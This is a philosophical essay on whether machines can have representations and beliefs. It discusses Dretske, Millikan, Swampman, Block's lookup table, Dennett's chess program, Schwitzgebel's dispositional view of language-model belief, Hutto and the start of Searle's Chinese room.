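On Dretske's strict definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains it, a state R indicates a condition C if and only if the probability of C given R is 1, so long as certain background conditions, which he calls "channel conditions", hold. C need not cause R, since the two may have a common cause, but the connection can't be a coincidence. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates that.

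Other theorists, mentioned in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), have a weaker requirement. They hold that a state carries the information that C if it makes C more probable, even if it doesn't make C certain. Such a state is an informational state.

A fuel gauge shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a car's tank is empty 10% of the times the driver looks at the gauge. The needle shows E in 95% of those cases and in 2% of the cases when the tank isn't empty.

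P(E) = (0.10 × 0.95) + (0.90 × 0.02) = 0.113

P(empty | E) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 0.84

On the weaker definition, the needle carries the information that the tank is empty, because a reading of E raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.84. On Dretske's definition it doesn't, because about one E reading in six comes from a tank with fuel in it. Without these false alarms, P(empty | E) would be 1 and the needle would meet his definition, even if it still failed to point to E for 5% of empty tanks.

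Dretske can also appeal to channel conditions. Suppose every false alarm comes from a loose wire. If sound wiring is a channel condition, a needle on "empty" indicates an empty tank when the wiring is sound, and indicates nothing about fuel when it isn't. This lets the gauge carry information despite the false alarms, but only by making it impossible for the needle to carry false information.

Under the weaker definition, a reading of E can carry the information that the tank is empty even when the tank is full. But the reading also makes it more probable that the wire is loose, that the car has come a long way, and that its driver is forgetful. It would be odd to call the needle mistaken whenever one of these is false.

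Even so, information is selective in a way that resembles thought. The course notes *Dretske's Compass* point out that Jay may believe that Peter Parker is a student without believing that Spiderman is, although they are the same person. Similarly, a compass indicates magnetic north but doesn't indicate where your friend lives, even if she lives in that direction. Dretske concluded that even a compass has states with original content. But those states can't be false, so the compass is still far from having beliefs.

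### Belief as indication under optimal conditions

Robert Stalnaker, in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, used indication to explain belief. Roughly, we believe that P if we are in a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only if P were true, and because of P or something that entails P. A belief can be false because actual conditions are often not optimal. Stalnaker also thinks that believing P disposes us to act in ways that would tend to satisfy our desires if P and our other beliefs were true. Neither part of this account requires sentences in the head.

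The first half of this account works quite well for the gauge. When the wiring is sound, the needle points to E only if the tank is empty, and the empty tank causes it to point there. When a loose wire makes the needle point to E while there is still fuel in the tank, we can say that the needle still means "empty" and is wrong.

But someone has to say which conditions are optimal. A mechanic who wanted to detect a loose wire could keep the tank full and watch the needle, which would then point to E only if the wire was loose. Nothing in the gauge makes the driver's conditions optimal rather than the mechanic's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes a similar point about a column of mercury, which responds to both temperature and pressure and can be used to measure either.

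The entry also reports objections from Jerry Fodor to theories that appeal to normal conditions. Even in good light, a dog causes thoughts of dogs through a pattern on the retina, so good light doesn't settle whether those thoughts are about the dog or the pattern. And if a brain state means *dog* in good light, we still need a reason to think it means *dog* in fog rather than *dog or fox*.

Stalnaker's account also includes action. A driver who thinks the tank is empty looks for a petrol station, and one who thinks the wire is loose looks under the dashboard. The gauge doesn't act, so the half of the account that could distinguish these contents doesn't apply to it.

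### The disjunction problem

Suppose a state represents whatever causes it. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If the paper caused her cat-representation, on this theory the paper is one of the things it represents, and she hasn't made a mistake. Every apparent error becomes a correct representation of something broader, such as *cat or crumpled paper*. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

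Dretske's strict definition leads to the same result. If a state's content is just the information it carries, its content is true whenever the state occurs. In the gauge, the probability of "the tank is empty or the wire is loose" given E is 1, so that is what the needle indicates, and what it indicates is always true. Dretske recognised that this wasn't good enough. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes him as saying that what matters is "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong".

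The problem also arises without error. If you ask me what kind of animal Fido is, your question makes me think of dogs, but my thought isn't about *dogs or questions about Fido*.

A related problem is that the fuel is not the needle's nearest cause. Fuel moves a float, the float changes a current, and the current moves the needle. Suppose the needle shows E exactly when the current is low. If a state represents whatever it makes most probable, the needle represents the current better than it represents the fuel. A good theory has to exclude both the disjunction and the current. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* calls doing both "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities. It examines 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids.

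Fodor's own solution was that some causes depend on others. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing such thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing them if foxes didn't. So the thoughts are about dogs. This doesn't work for the gauge. If we disconnect the float, an empty tank no longer moves the needle to E, but a loose wire still does. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the same difficulty for brains, since an electrode could set off the relevant neurons whether or not dogs could. It is also hard to explain why foxes would cause the thought only because dogs do, without saying that the thought already means *dog*.

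Dretske's first solution, in 1981, was to look at how a state acquires its content. During a learning period, a teacher makes sure that the pupil applies a representation only to dogs. The representation means whatever it indicates by the end of that period, so if a fox sets it off later, the pupil has made a mistake. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that if a fox had appeared just before the lessons ended, it would have set off the representation too, so perhaps the pupil learned to represent *dogs or foxes*. Saying that the teacher meant dogs would explain content by appealing to the teacher's thoughts, which already have content.

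With computers, the first objection is sometimes easy to answer, because engineers can stop changing a network's connections on a particular day. The second objection remains just as strong. If a network never saw a fox in training but would have classified one as a dog, we can't tell from when training ended whether it learned to recognize only dogs or both dogs and foxes.

### A bacterium and a magnet

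Dretske then proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can fail to perform its function, as a stopped heart does, so a state can have the function of indicating C even when C is absent.

His test case was a kind of ocean bacterium that can't live where there is much oxygen. It contains tiny magnets, which pull it towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with less oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead the bacterium up into water with enough oxygen to kill it. This looks like a mistake that doesn't depend on any human interpreting the bacterium's states.

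Whether this is a mistake depends on the magnets' function. If it is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where that water is. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly, and the bacterium dies because that direction no longer leads to safety. Selection doesn't seem to favour either description, because the bacterium's ancestors found oxygen-free water by following the magnetic field.

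Giving the bacterium another sense wouldn't make its content determinate. If it could also detect oxygen-free water by the lack of light, its state might have the function of indicating *magnetic north or reduced light*. Dretske therefore suggested, in 1986, that a creature can have determinate contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. There would then be no fixed list of nearby signals for its state to represent. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the creature dies, because learning stops then. The requirement also seems to imply that an animal's innate perceptual states can't misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe.

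Part of Dretske's difficulty was determining which features of the world selection picks out. Ruth Millikan thought he was also looking for function in the wrong place.

### Looking at what uses the state

Millikan argues that a perceptual system's function can't be to produce states that correlate with something. Your visual system can't have the job of making sure everyone else's visual systems respond to red only when red is present. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of it point towards a better theory.

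Millikan looks instead at the system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. In her version of teleosemantics, a representation's content is roughly the condition that had to hold for its consumers to do their job in the normal way. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving is useful when there is danger, which is why beavers still respond to the signal. So the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

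On this view, the pull on the bacterium represents the direction of oxygen-free water. The bacterium's swimming apparatus needed the pull to lead to such water, and a magnetic field that led elsewhere was of no use. The bar magnet therefore makes the pull misrepresent where oxygen-free water is.

In other cases, it is less clear what a state represents. Suppose that rabbits evolve neurons that fire when dogs are near and make the rabbits freeze. Millikan and Karen Neander can say that the neurons represent dogs and not things that merely look like dogs, because dogs are what eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar replied that *predator with such-and-such features* explains the rabbits' success better than *dog* does. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga thinks that existing accounts haven't solved this kind of indeterminacy, and he proposes a version of teleosemantics that appeals to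 explanation. Functions make error possible, but people who agree that a rabbit has made an error can still disagree about what it got wrong.

### Making meaning do some work

In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), Dretske turned from what gives a state its meaning to what meaning does for the system that has it. He argued that for a computer to think with its symbols, they have to mean something to the computer, not just to us, and their meaning has to affect what it does. Adding cameras and microphones isn't enough, because a state can carry information about the world without that fact explaining anything the machine does.

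The distinction is easy to miss, because a symbol that means something can still cause things. Dretske later gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else or nothing. *It Is What You Think* quotes him describing a common worry among materialists that all mental content is like this, and that what our thoughts mean never helps explain what we do.

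Dretske's answer was learning. Suppose a tone sounds in a rat's cage shortly before food arrives. At first, the brain state the tone produces has no particular connection to going to the feeder. The rat sometimes goes there after the tone and finds food, so the state comes to cause that movement. It now causes the movement partly because it indicated food. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, but he still required it for a state's content to explain behaviour.

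A thermostat's metal strip also controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature, but an engineer had to know what the strip indicated and wire it accordingly. In the rat, nobody needed to know what the brain state indicated.

This test is hard for a program with hand-written rules to pass, but it is less obvious that a machine that learns will fail it.

### Swampman, and a program assembled by chance

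If content depends on history, a thing with the wrong history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This duplicate, known as Swampman, walks and talks just like the original. But no ancestor of his survived because of states like his, and he hasn't learned anything, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs. Landau and Keren (2026) use this case in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to ask whether artificial systems also need a particular kind of history.

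Many people find this hard to believe. If Swampman steps aside to avoid a bus, it seems perverse to deny that he thinks a bus is coming. But intuitions about him depend on his surroundings as well as his brain. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes a Swampman in a place with no familiar kinds of thing, where the light is too chaotic to carry information about what is around him. People who are sure that the ordinary Swampman thinks may hesitate to say that this one is thinking about anything in particular.

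Teleosemanticists can also question the intuition that Swampman has beliefs. They usually present their view as a theory of what content is, just as chemistry offers a theory of what water is. We can recognise water without knowing its composition, and a liquid that looks and tastes like water might be something else. Similarly, Swampman's states might only resemble beliefs. This reply would be more persuasive if history made a difference to what we want beliefs to explain, but everything Swampman does for the rest of the day has the same immediate causes as it would have in his double.

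The same problem arises for software. By an extremely unlikely coincidence, a failing disk could scramble a file into an exact copy of a program that learned to drive. Both programs would steer a car in the same way. A teleosemanticist who grants the trained program beliefs about the road must deny them to the accidental one, even though no test of either program could tell them apart. An ordinary copy differs from the accidental one because its structure results from what the trained program learned.

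The accidental program also doesn't have to stay meaningless. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Landau and Keren describe, agrees that Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but thinks Swampman can acquire them as he interacts with things, gets feedback, and settles into patterns of success. Similarly, the accidental program's states can acquire functions if it keeps learning on the road.

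Shea's reply makes the result less strange, but it still seems odd that the program would have no beliefs in its first minute of driving and some after a week, if it has driven equally well throughout.

### Does training give a machine functions of its own?

The fuel gauge has a function because someone designed it to show the fuel level. This function can't explain original content, because it depends on the designer's intentions, which already have content. Teleosemantics needs functions produced by a process that doesn't depend on anyone's thoughts about what the states mean.

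Suppose a car's computer learns to warn its driver about running out of fuel. It receives the float reading, the distance since the last refuelling, and the sound of the engine. Its connections start with random strengths, so its first warnings are useless. After each trip, a program compares the warning with whether the car ran out of fuel, and slightly adjusts each connection in the direction that would have reduced the error. Eventually, the computer develops an inner state, F, that comes on when the tank is nearly empty and triggers the warning.

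The car's training seems to satisfy the selection requirement, since F controls the warning because it helped to get past warnings right. The training is not natural selection, because cars don't reproduce. But David Papineau and Dretske both allow functions to come from learning, and Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things rather than others can count as selection even when nothing is copied. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models also satisfies the requirement.

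However, training by error correction is hard to reconcile with Dretske's strict definition of information. If F ever comes on during training when there is plenty of fuel, the probability of low fuel given F is less than 1. Dretske would have to exclude those occasions by appealing to channel conditions, or say that F didn't indicate low fuel during training. Yet error correction relies on such mistakes. The probability-raising definition allows for these mistakes more easily, because F can become a better sign of low fuel as training goes on.

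The engineers decided that the computer should predict running out of fuel, but that doesn't make F's function theirs. A psychologist also decides what a rat in a cage will learn, and we don't conclude that the rat's expectation of food belongs to the psychologist. Whose function it is depends on how the inner state got its role. An engineer gave the gauge's needle its role by thinking about what it would indicate, whereas the people who trained the car's computer may not know that F exists.

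Training can also favour a state that the engineers don't want. Suppose that, instead of recording whether the car ran out of fuel, they ask mechanics to label each trip "low fuel" or "enough fuel". The mechanics just copy the old gauge, including the errors caused by its loose wire. Training now favours a state that tracks the gauge rather than the fuel. On a selection theory, F may therefore represent what the needle shows. The mismatch wouldn't matter if F's function were just whatever the engineers intended.

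A more serious worry is that nothing is good or bad for the car. Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. F seems to fit this definition, but so does a man's grip on an electrified pole when the current keeps him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does, although that is hardly its function. Wright later added that Z must be a "virtue", which in natural selection means that it is adaptive. F probably doesn't qualify if a virtue has to benefit the thing that has the function, but it does if doing better at the task is enough.

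Dretske's account of learning doesn't settle whether F has a function of its own, because his examples are animals that benefit from what they learn. But the fact that people arranged the training isn't enough to show that F lacks one. Someone who denies that it has one has to explain why benefit matters to content, and not just to whether we should care about the car.

### Paramecia, coins and belief

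If fuel gauges represent things, we may wonder where representation stops. Fodor addressed this in his 1986 paper *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*, and Aguilera Dreyse explains and criticises his argument in *Mindedness* (2013). A paramecium is a single-celled animal that moves away from bright light. It can respond to light because laws of nature connect the light's intensity with what happens in the cell. But being a crumpled shirt is a property that figures in no law of nature. Crumpled shirts come in many colours and shapes, so a creature that recognises one as a crumpled shirt must do more than react to a single physical property. Fodor proposed that a system is a plausible candidate for having mental representations only if it can respond selectively to properties that figure in no law.

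Aguilera Dreyse objects that a vending machine can do so too. He imagines one that sells drinks for a pound. If it takes every British coin from a penny to a pound, it responds in the same way to all 4,563 combinations that make exactly a pound, even though no physical law is about being a pound's worth of coins. It also gives the right change. So by Fodor's criterion it is a candidate for having mental representations, which Aguilera Dreyse finds unacceptable.

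Fodor's criterion doesn't mention where a state's content comes from, so it doesn't exclude the machine on the grounds that its states are about pounds only because its designers meant them to be. Aguilera Dreyse also notes that many of the things animals perceive, such as trees and horses, are natural kinds that may well figure in laws. An animal that could recognise only these would fail the test despite having rich perception. Fodor later accepted that what matters is whether a system can use some kind of inference to go beyond what its sensors detect directly.

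Fodor thought that a belief must play the right role as well as represent something. He was willing to say that the strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, but he thought any theory on which thermostats have beliefs and desires would refute itself.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, gives a stricter account of representation. A state of the kind Wu discusses must stand for something, the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it must be able to misrepresent. The misrepresentation must also count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. The bacterium led upwards by a magnet doesn't seem to meet this last condition, because although it dies, nothing in it treats the magnet's pull as misleading.

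Wu doubts that Dretske's appeal to learning explains how such representations first arise, because the learner must already have the right kind of organisation for its states to acquire functions. This may be too pessimistic about simple learners. The car's computer needs connections and a way to change them, but it doesn't need to represent fuel before training. Wu's condition does cause trouble after training. If the engineers remove the program that compares warnings with results, the computer can still be wrong, but it can no longer correct itself.

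To come closer to belief, F would have to combine with other states and have more than one use. If F only turns on a warning light, nothing the car does favours "the tank is nearly empty" over "the float is low", just as nothing in the simple thermostat favoured the room over the air by its sensor. Suppose the computer also keeps track of where the car last refuelled, how far away the next petrol station is, and how reliable the float has been. If F comes on just after the driver has filled the tank, the computer checks the float, so it has some way to find out if F is wrong. If F comes on in the mountains, the computer picks a shorter route, and if the driver asks whether she can lend the car to a friend, it tells her to refuel first. As with the enriched thermostat, these responses give some reason to say that F is about the more distant thing, the fuel.

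## A lookup table and a chess program that behave like believers

The car's fuel computer had an inner state, F, that arguably represented a nearly empty tank, but it was unclear whether F did enough to count as a belief. Some philosophers doubt that a believer needs inner states that represent things. If believing something just means behaving in certain ways, or being disposed to, then what goes on inside shouldn't matter. Philosophers have tested this idea on an imaginary machine that talks like a person but only looks up its replies, and on a real chess program that played as if it had a belief that nobody could find in its code.

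### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a person and a machine taking turns typing sentences for an hour. Typing speed is limited, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep the replies convincing, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.

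The person types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour. The machine would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

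Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being clever. The definition avoids some familiar objections to behaviourism because it requires only a capacity. A paralysed person who doesn't respond to questions and someone who pretends to be stupid can both still have the capacity to respond sensibly. But the lookup machine has it too, and it doesn't think. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

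Block accepts that a thinker could work very differently from us. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible talk isn't thinking. If he is right, a machine that uses this method may type that Aunt Bertha's garden needs rain, but it doesn't believe it.

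### The size of the table

We can simplify the machine by giving it one reply to each thing the person might have typed so far. Suppose the person uses only 26 letters and a space, and types 100 characters in all. There are 27 possibilities for each character, so the number of entries is

27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴³

Most of these strings are gibberish, but the machine still needs a reply to each, such as "I beg your pardon?" The machine's replies don't add to the number of entries, because each input has one fixed reply, so what the person types determines the whole conversation. If the person types 200 characters, the number of entries is squared, to about 10²⁸⁶.

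*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even at one bit per entry, the table for 100 characters would need more than 10²³ universes. Leaving out gibberish would reduce it to about 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or 10³⁰, using an estimate that English carries about one bit per character. But the number still doubles with each further character. Even after rounding the capacity of the universe up to 10²⁰⁰ bits, Shieber finds that a machine relying on memorised replies would run out after about 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also accounts for the time that signals need to travel, and Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the resulting limit as a few seconds.

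Block had anticipated this objection and estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. The definition is meant to state what intelligence is, so it is wrong if it would count an unintelligent machine as intelligent, even one too large to build.

Shieber accepts this, but he thinks the size of the table matters when we treat conversation as evidence. If an actual machine talks sensibly for an hour, we can be practically certain that it isn't just retrieving memorised replies. This seems right and is compatible with Block's conclusion. But ruling out a pure lookup table doesn't rule out every shallow method. Block suggests that a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with tricks for changing the subject, might do as well as most people. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup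 Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could make the table much smaller. On his estimate, it needs about 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰ nodes for an hour's conversation.

Daniel Dennett proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new definition puts a condition on what happens inside the machine.

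### Whose intelligence is it?

Block also says that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Block's point doesn't apply to every machine people build, because one with general methods for learning and solving problems could make a pun that no programmer had thought of.

However, Block says in a note that the machine would be unintelligent even if nobody had programmed it. He considers a copy that came into existence by a cosmic accident and, like the driving program that a failing disk assembled by chance, owed nothing to anyone's thoughts. He says the copy would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as simple.

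McDermott thinks the lookup table's processing might not be as trivial as it looks. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to say the program has beliefs. Programmers often speed up programs by replacing calculations with stored results. If an automatic procedure could do this to the whole program, the result would be a giant lookup table whose replies nobody had to think up. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program, although the table would have a shorter lifespan.

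But a program that looks up 7 × 7 in a table gives the right answer without multiplying. If believing, like multiplying, depends on how the answer is produced, then optimising a program this way could remove its beliefs without changing its output. McDermott's argument makes it harder to dismiss the idea that the table has beliefs, but only someone who already thinks beliefs survive this kind of optimisation has to accept it.

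Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the view that the table does have a mind. Pelczar describes a computer that takes over from someone's brain and controls the body using an enormous set of spreadsheets. On each sheet, the first column lists possible states of the senses, the second gives the movement to make, and the third gives the number of the next sheet to open. The body behaves as it did before. According to Pelczar's input-output functionalism, if your brain gives you the belief that voles are mammals, any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as your brain's has that belief too.

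Most functionalists don't go this far, and they don't have to. State functionalists define a belief partly by its relations to other mental states, as in the toy theory about umbrellas, where a belief and a separate desire together caused an action. In the workbook, the only thing that changes is which sheet is open, and there is no obvious way to divide that into a belief and a separate desire.

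In an example that McDermott uses for another purpose, a person tells the machine, "My name is Pradeep." If she later asks what her name is, the machine types "Pradeep", and if she asks how many letters it has, the machine types "seven". Someone who believed that her name was Pradeep could answer both questions from that one belief. The machine instead uses two entries, which agree only because whoever filled in the table made them agree. If an engineer changed the first entry to "Michio", the second would still be "seven".

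The machine therefore gives us a reason to doubt that behaviour is sufficient for belief. But it stores sentences, although their content is derived, and its place in the table carries information about what the person has typed. These inner states could count as representations, so even if Pelczar is right that the machine has beliefs, it isn't an example of a believer without representations.

### A belief that isn't in the program

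In the 1970s, Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett used the example against Fodor's representationalism.

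A program could come to play like this if it chose moves by scoring one point for every square its pieces can move to. After each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to four squares. From h5, it could move to thirteen. Moving the king's knight to its usual square increases the knight's moves only from three to five. The program will therefore tend to bring out its queen, although its code only counts squares.

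Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that we should distinguish the representations a program computes with from the rules it follows. The chess program has to represent the positions of the pieces, because its calculations operate on those representations. Its rules can be explicit or built into the way the machine works, and a tendency can emerge from them without anyone having written it down. Some rules have to be built in, because a machine that needed an explicit rule for applying each rule would never get started. According to Fodor, "get the queen out early" describes how the program plays, but the program need not represent it.

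This reply preserves the claim that thinking requires representations. But if the program really believes that it should get its queen out early, the simple version of representationalism is wrong, because not every belief has a representation of its own. Otherwise, the designer's description is literally false and is only a convenient way to predict the program's moves.

There is a good case for denying that the chess program believes it should get its queen out early. A person with that belief might change her mind after losing her queen a few times, recommend the move to a pupil, or expect other good players to make it. The program does none of these things. It has a habit that an opponent can exploit, and calling the habit a belief makes it sound more flexible than it is.

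### Explicit and implicit belief

People also seem to have beliefs that they don't store individually. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than twenty, fewer than twenty-one, and so on, and nobody has room to store all of those. Representationalists therefore usually distinguish explicit beliefs, which have their own stored representations, from implicit ones, which a person can easily derive from what she has stored.

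The chess program might have something like implicit beliefs. If it stores the position of every piece, it may be able to work out that White has more pawns than Black, even if it hasn't stored that fact. But its supposed belief that it should get its queen out early is not implicit in this sense, because the program couldn't derive it from the positions of the pieces and may have no way of representing it.

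The distinction is less clear if our inner representations are like maps, as David Lewis and others suggested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if you move a mountain further north on a map, you also change its distance from the coast and the direction to walk from there to an oasis. If you had only changed a sentence about the mountain, you would have to infer these other changes separately. The map has no separate part for each of these beliefs. But it is hard to draw a map that shows some lakes east of the mountain without showing a particular number of them, and a single map can't easily represent inconsistent beliefs.

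Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, asks what Fodor would say to someone who agreed that inner states with content cause what we do, but thought these states were too unlike our everyday beliefs to vindicate everyday talk about belief. He compares beliefs to genes. Treating each gene as a separate message written in DNA was very helpful, but once biologists understood the mechanisms better, they found that this picture didn't match them exactly. Similarly, scientists might find plenty of representations in a brain or a computer, but none that corresponds to "I should get my queen out early".

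The chess program suggests only that beliefs and representations may not correspond one to one. A program with no representation of the board still couldn't bring its queen out at all.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists don't expect to find a representation for each belief. Eric Schwitzgebel divides the dispositions that make up a belief into three kinds. If Ann believes there is beer in the fridge, she has behavioural dispositions, such as a disposition to go to the fridge when she wants a beer. She has cognitive dispositions, such as a disposition to conclude that Jennifer is near some beer when she learns that Jennifer is in the kitchen. She also has phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain experiences, such as surprise if she opens the fridge and the beer is gone.

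A believer need not display any of these dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone in Moscow in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and an American who never travels but believes that there is at least one church in Nice. A dispositionalist can say that the first would speak up if it were safe. Critics object that the list of such conditions quickly becomes unwieldy. But many accepted claims in physics also hold only if other things are equal, so it may be unfair to demand a complete list.

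Schwitzgebel has applied this approach to language models, the programs behind chatbots. On his proposal, a model has a belief in a weaker sense, which he marks with an asterisk, if it meets conditions like these:

- It consistently gives the same answer when someone asks about the matter directly.
- It often relies on that answer when it is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies the answer or claims not to know it.
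- It draws obvious conclusions from it when they matter to the conversation.

The proposal needs the asterisk because it leaves out experiences like surprise. One of his examples was GPT-4, a model from 2023. It disagreed when he suggested that Nice was the capital of France, and it used the fact that Paris is the capital to suggest other places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. But its answers about the order of the elements in the periodic table were too inconsistent for it to have even an asterisked belief about where cobalt was.

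One advantage of this proposal is that we can apply it without understanding the inside of a model. The disadvantage is that Block's table would meet all four conditions, at least for an hour. The table would even draw conclusions, though it might not seem to, if drawing a conclusion is just coming to have further dispositions of this kind. Schwitzgebel's full account of belief could still exclude the table, because the table presumably never feels surprised. A dispositionalist who wanted to exclude it for failing to reason, rather than for failing to feel, would have to appeal to how it produces its replies.

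### Beliefs that people half have

Dispositionalism works best for people whose dispositions conflict. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ben, who has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He would say so if you asked him, but the next morning he drives towards it as usual. Does he believe that the bridge is closed?

Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, lists the answers philosophers have given to questions of this kind. Some would conclude from what Ben sincerely says that he believes the bridge is closed, while others would conclude from what he does that he believes it is open. He might also switch between the two beliefs, or have both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all these answers. He thinks Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, and that once we have described what Ben is disposed to say, do and feel, we have described his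 state of mind as well as we can.

A computer could also be in between believing something and not believing it. A language model might tell a user, when asked, that a museum is closed on Mondays, and then schedule a visit there for Monday in the user's itinerary. We could describe both tendencies without deciding which one shows what the model believes. A representationalist might still want to know whether the model has stored "the museum is closed on Mondays" and failed to use it, which would matter to someone trying to fix the model.

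### Belief without content

Hutto explains such conflicts differently. He rejects what he calls the Content Requirement, the assumption that every belief must have content. On his view, the most basic beliefs are directed at situations but don't represent them in a way that could be true or false. Only creatures with language also have beliefs with content. A person's reflective belief can therefore conflict with a more basic one without contradicting it. Hutto thinks this also explains why we can't argue people out of their basic beliefs, because a state without content has no logical relations to the premises of an argument.

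He starts with a dog that chases a cat up a tree. The cat slips away, but the dog stays under the tree and barks. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is up there, but it's hard to say exactly what the dog believes. It might have barked the same way at a squirrel, so perhaps it only thinks there is something to chase. Nothing it does seems to show whether it has the concept of a cat or a tree.

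Peter Carruthers thinks that the problem lies with us, and that we may just lack the right words for what a dog thinks. On his view, even honeybees have thoughts with parts, such as the thought that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. Hutto replies that nobody has explained how a creature without language could have states with content. He regards teleosemantics as the best attempt, but thinks it explains only what a state is directed at. A belief also represents its object in a particular way, which is why someone can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* without believing that Eric Blair did, even though they are the same man. Natural selection can explain why an animal responds to a certain thing, but according to Hutto it can't explain why the animal would represent that thing in one way rather than another, or why it would need to represent it at all.

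Hutto also considers Tamar Gendler's view that automatic reactions like these are "aliefs" rather than beliefs. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has an alief about a small, round, black thing that looks like food. Hutto objects that this only renames the state, since Gendler still has to explain how the frog's alief gets its content.

Hutto's account of directedness is about animals and people, but a similar view of some machines is possible. The state F in the car's computer might be directed at low fuel because of how training shaped it, without representing the tank as nearly empty. If that were enough for a basic belief, the car would have one. Someone who extended the account to cars would first have to show that training can make a state directed at something, as evolution can.

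Hutto's argument comes closest in this debate to showing that there could be believers with no representations, but it depends heavily on the failure of existing theories of content, and a better theory might work even if none of those do. The fact that we struggle to say what the dog believes isn't strong evidence that its belief has no content. A vague content, such as that there is something to chase in the tree, would still be false once the cat had gone. Hutto defends calling contentless states beliefs partly because we ordinarily say that dogs believe things. But we also say that this dog is wrong about where the cat is, and a state that can't be true or false can't be wrong in that way.

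## A room and a program that manipulate symbols by rule

If a belief has to be about something, anyone who thinks computers could have beliefs must explain how a computer's states can be about anything. A functionalist can answer that these states get their content from how the computer uses them. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known attempt to show that use can't provide content, at least if using a symbol just means moving it around according to rules.

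Searle aimed the argument at a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

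Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing that he can't read. People outside give him a second batch, then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing back other symbols. They call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. He eventually follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand what any of them mean.

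We can set out the argument like this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Block's objection concerned a lookup table, which is one crude way of producing sensible replies. Searle's argument is meant to apply to every program, because a person could follow any purely formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. If the argument works, a computer could run the right program and print the Chinese for "he didn't eat the hamburger" without believing it.

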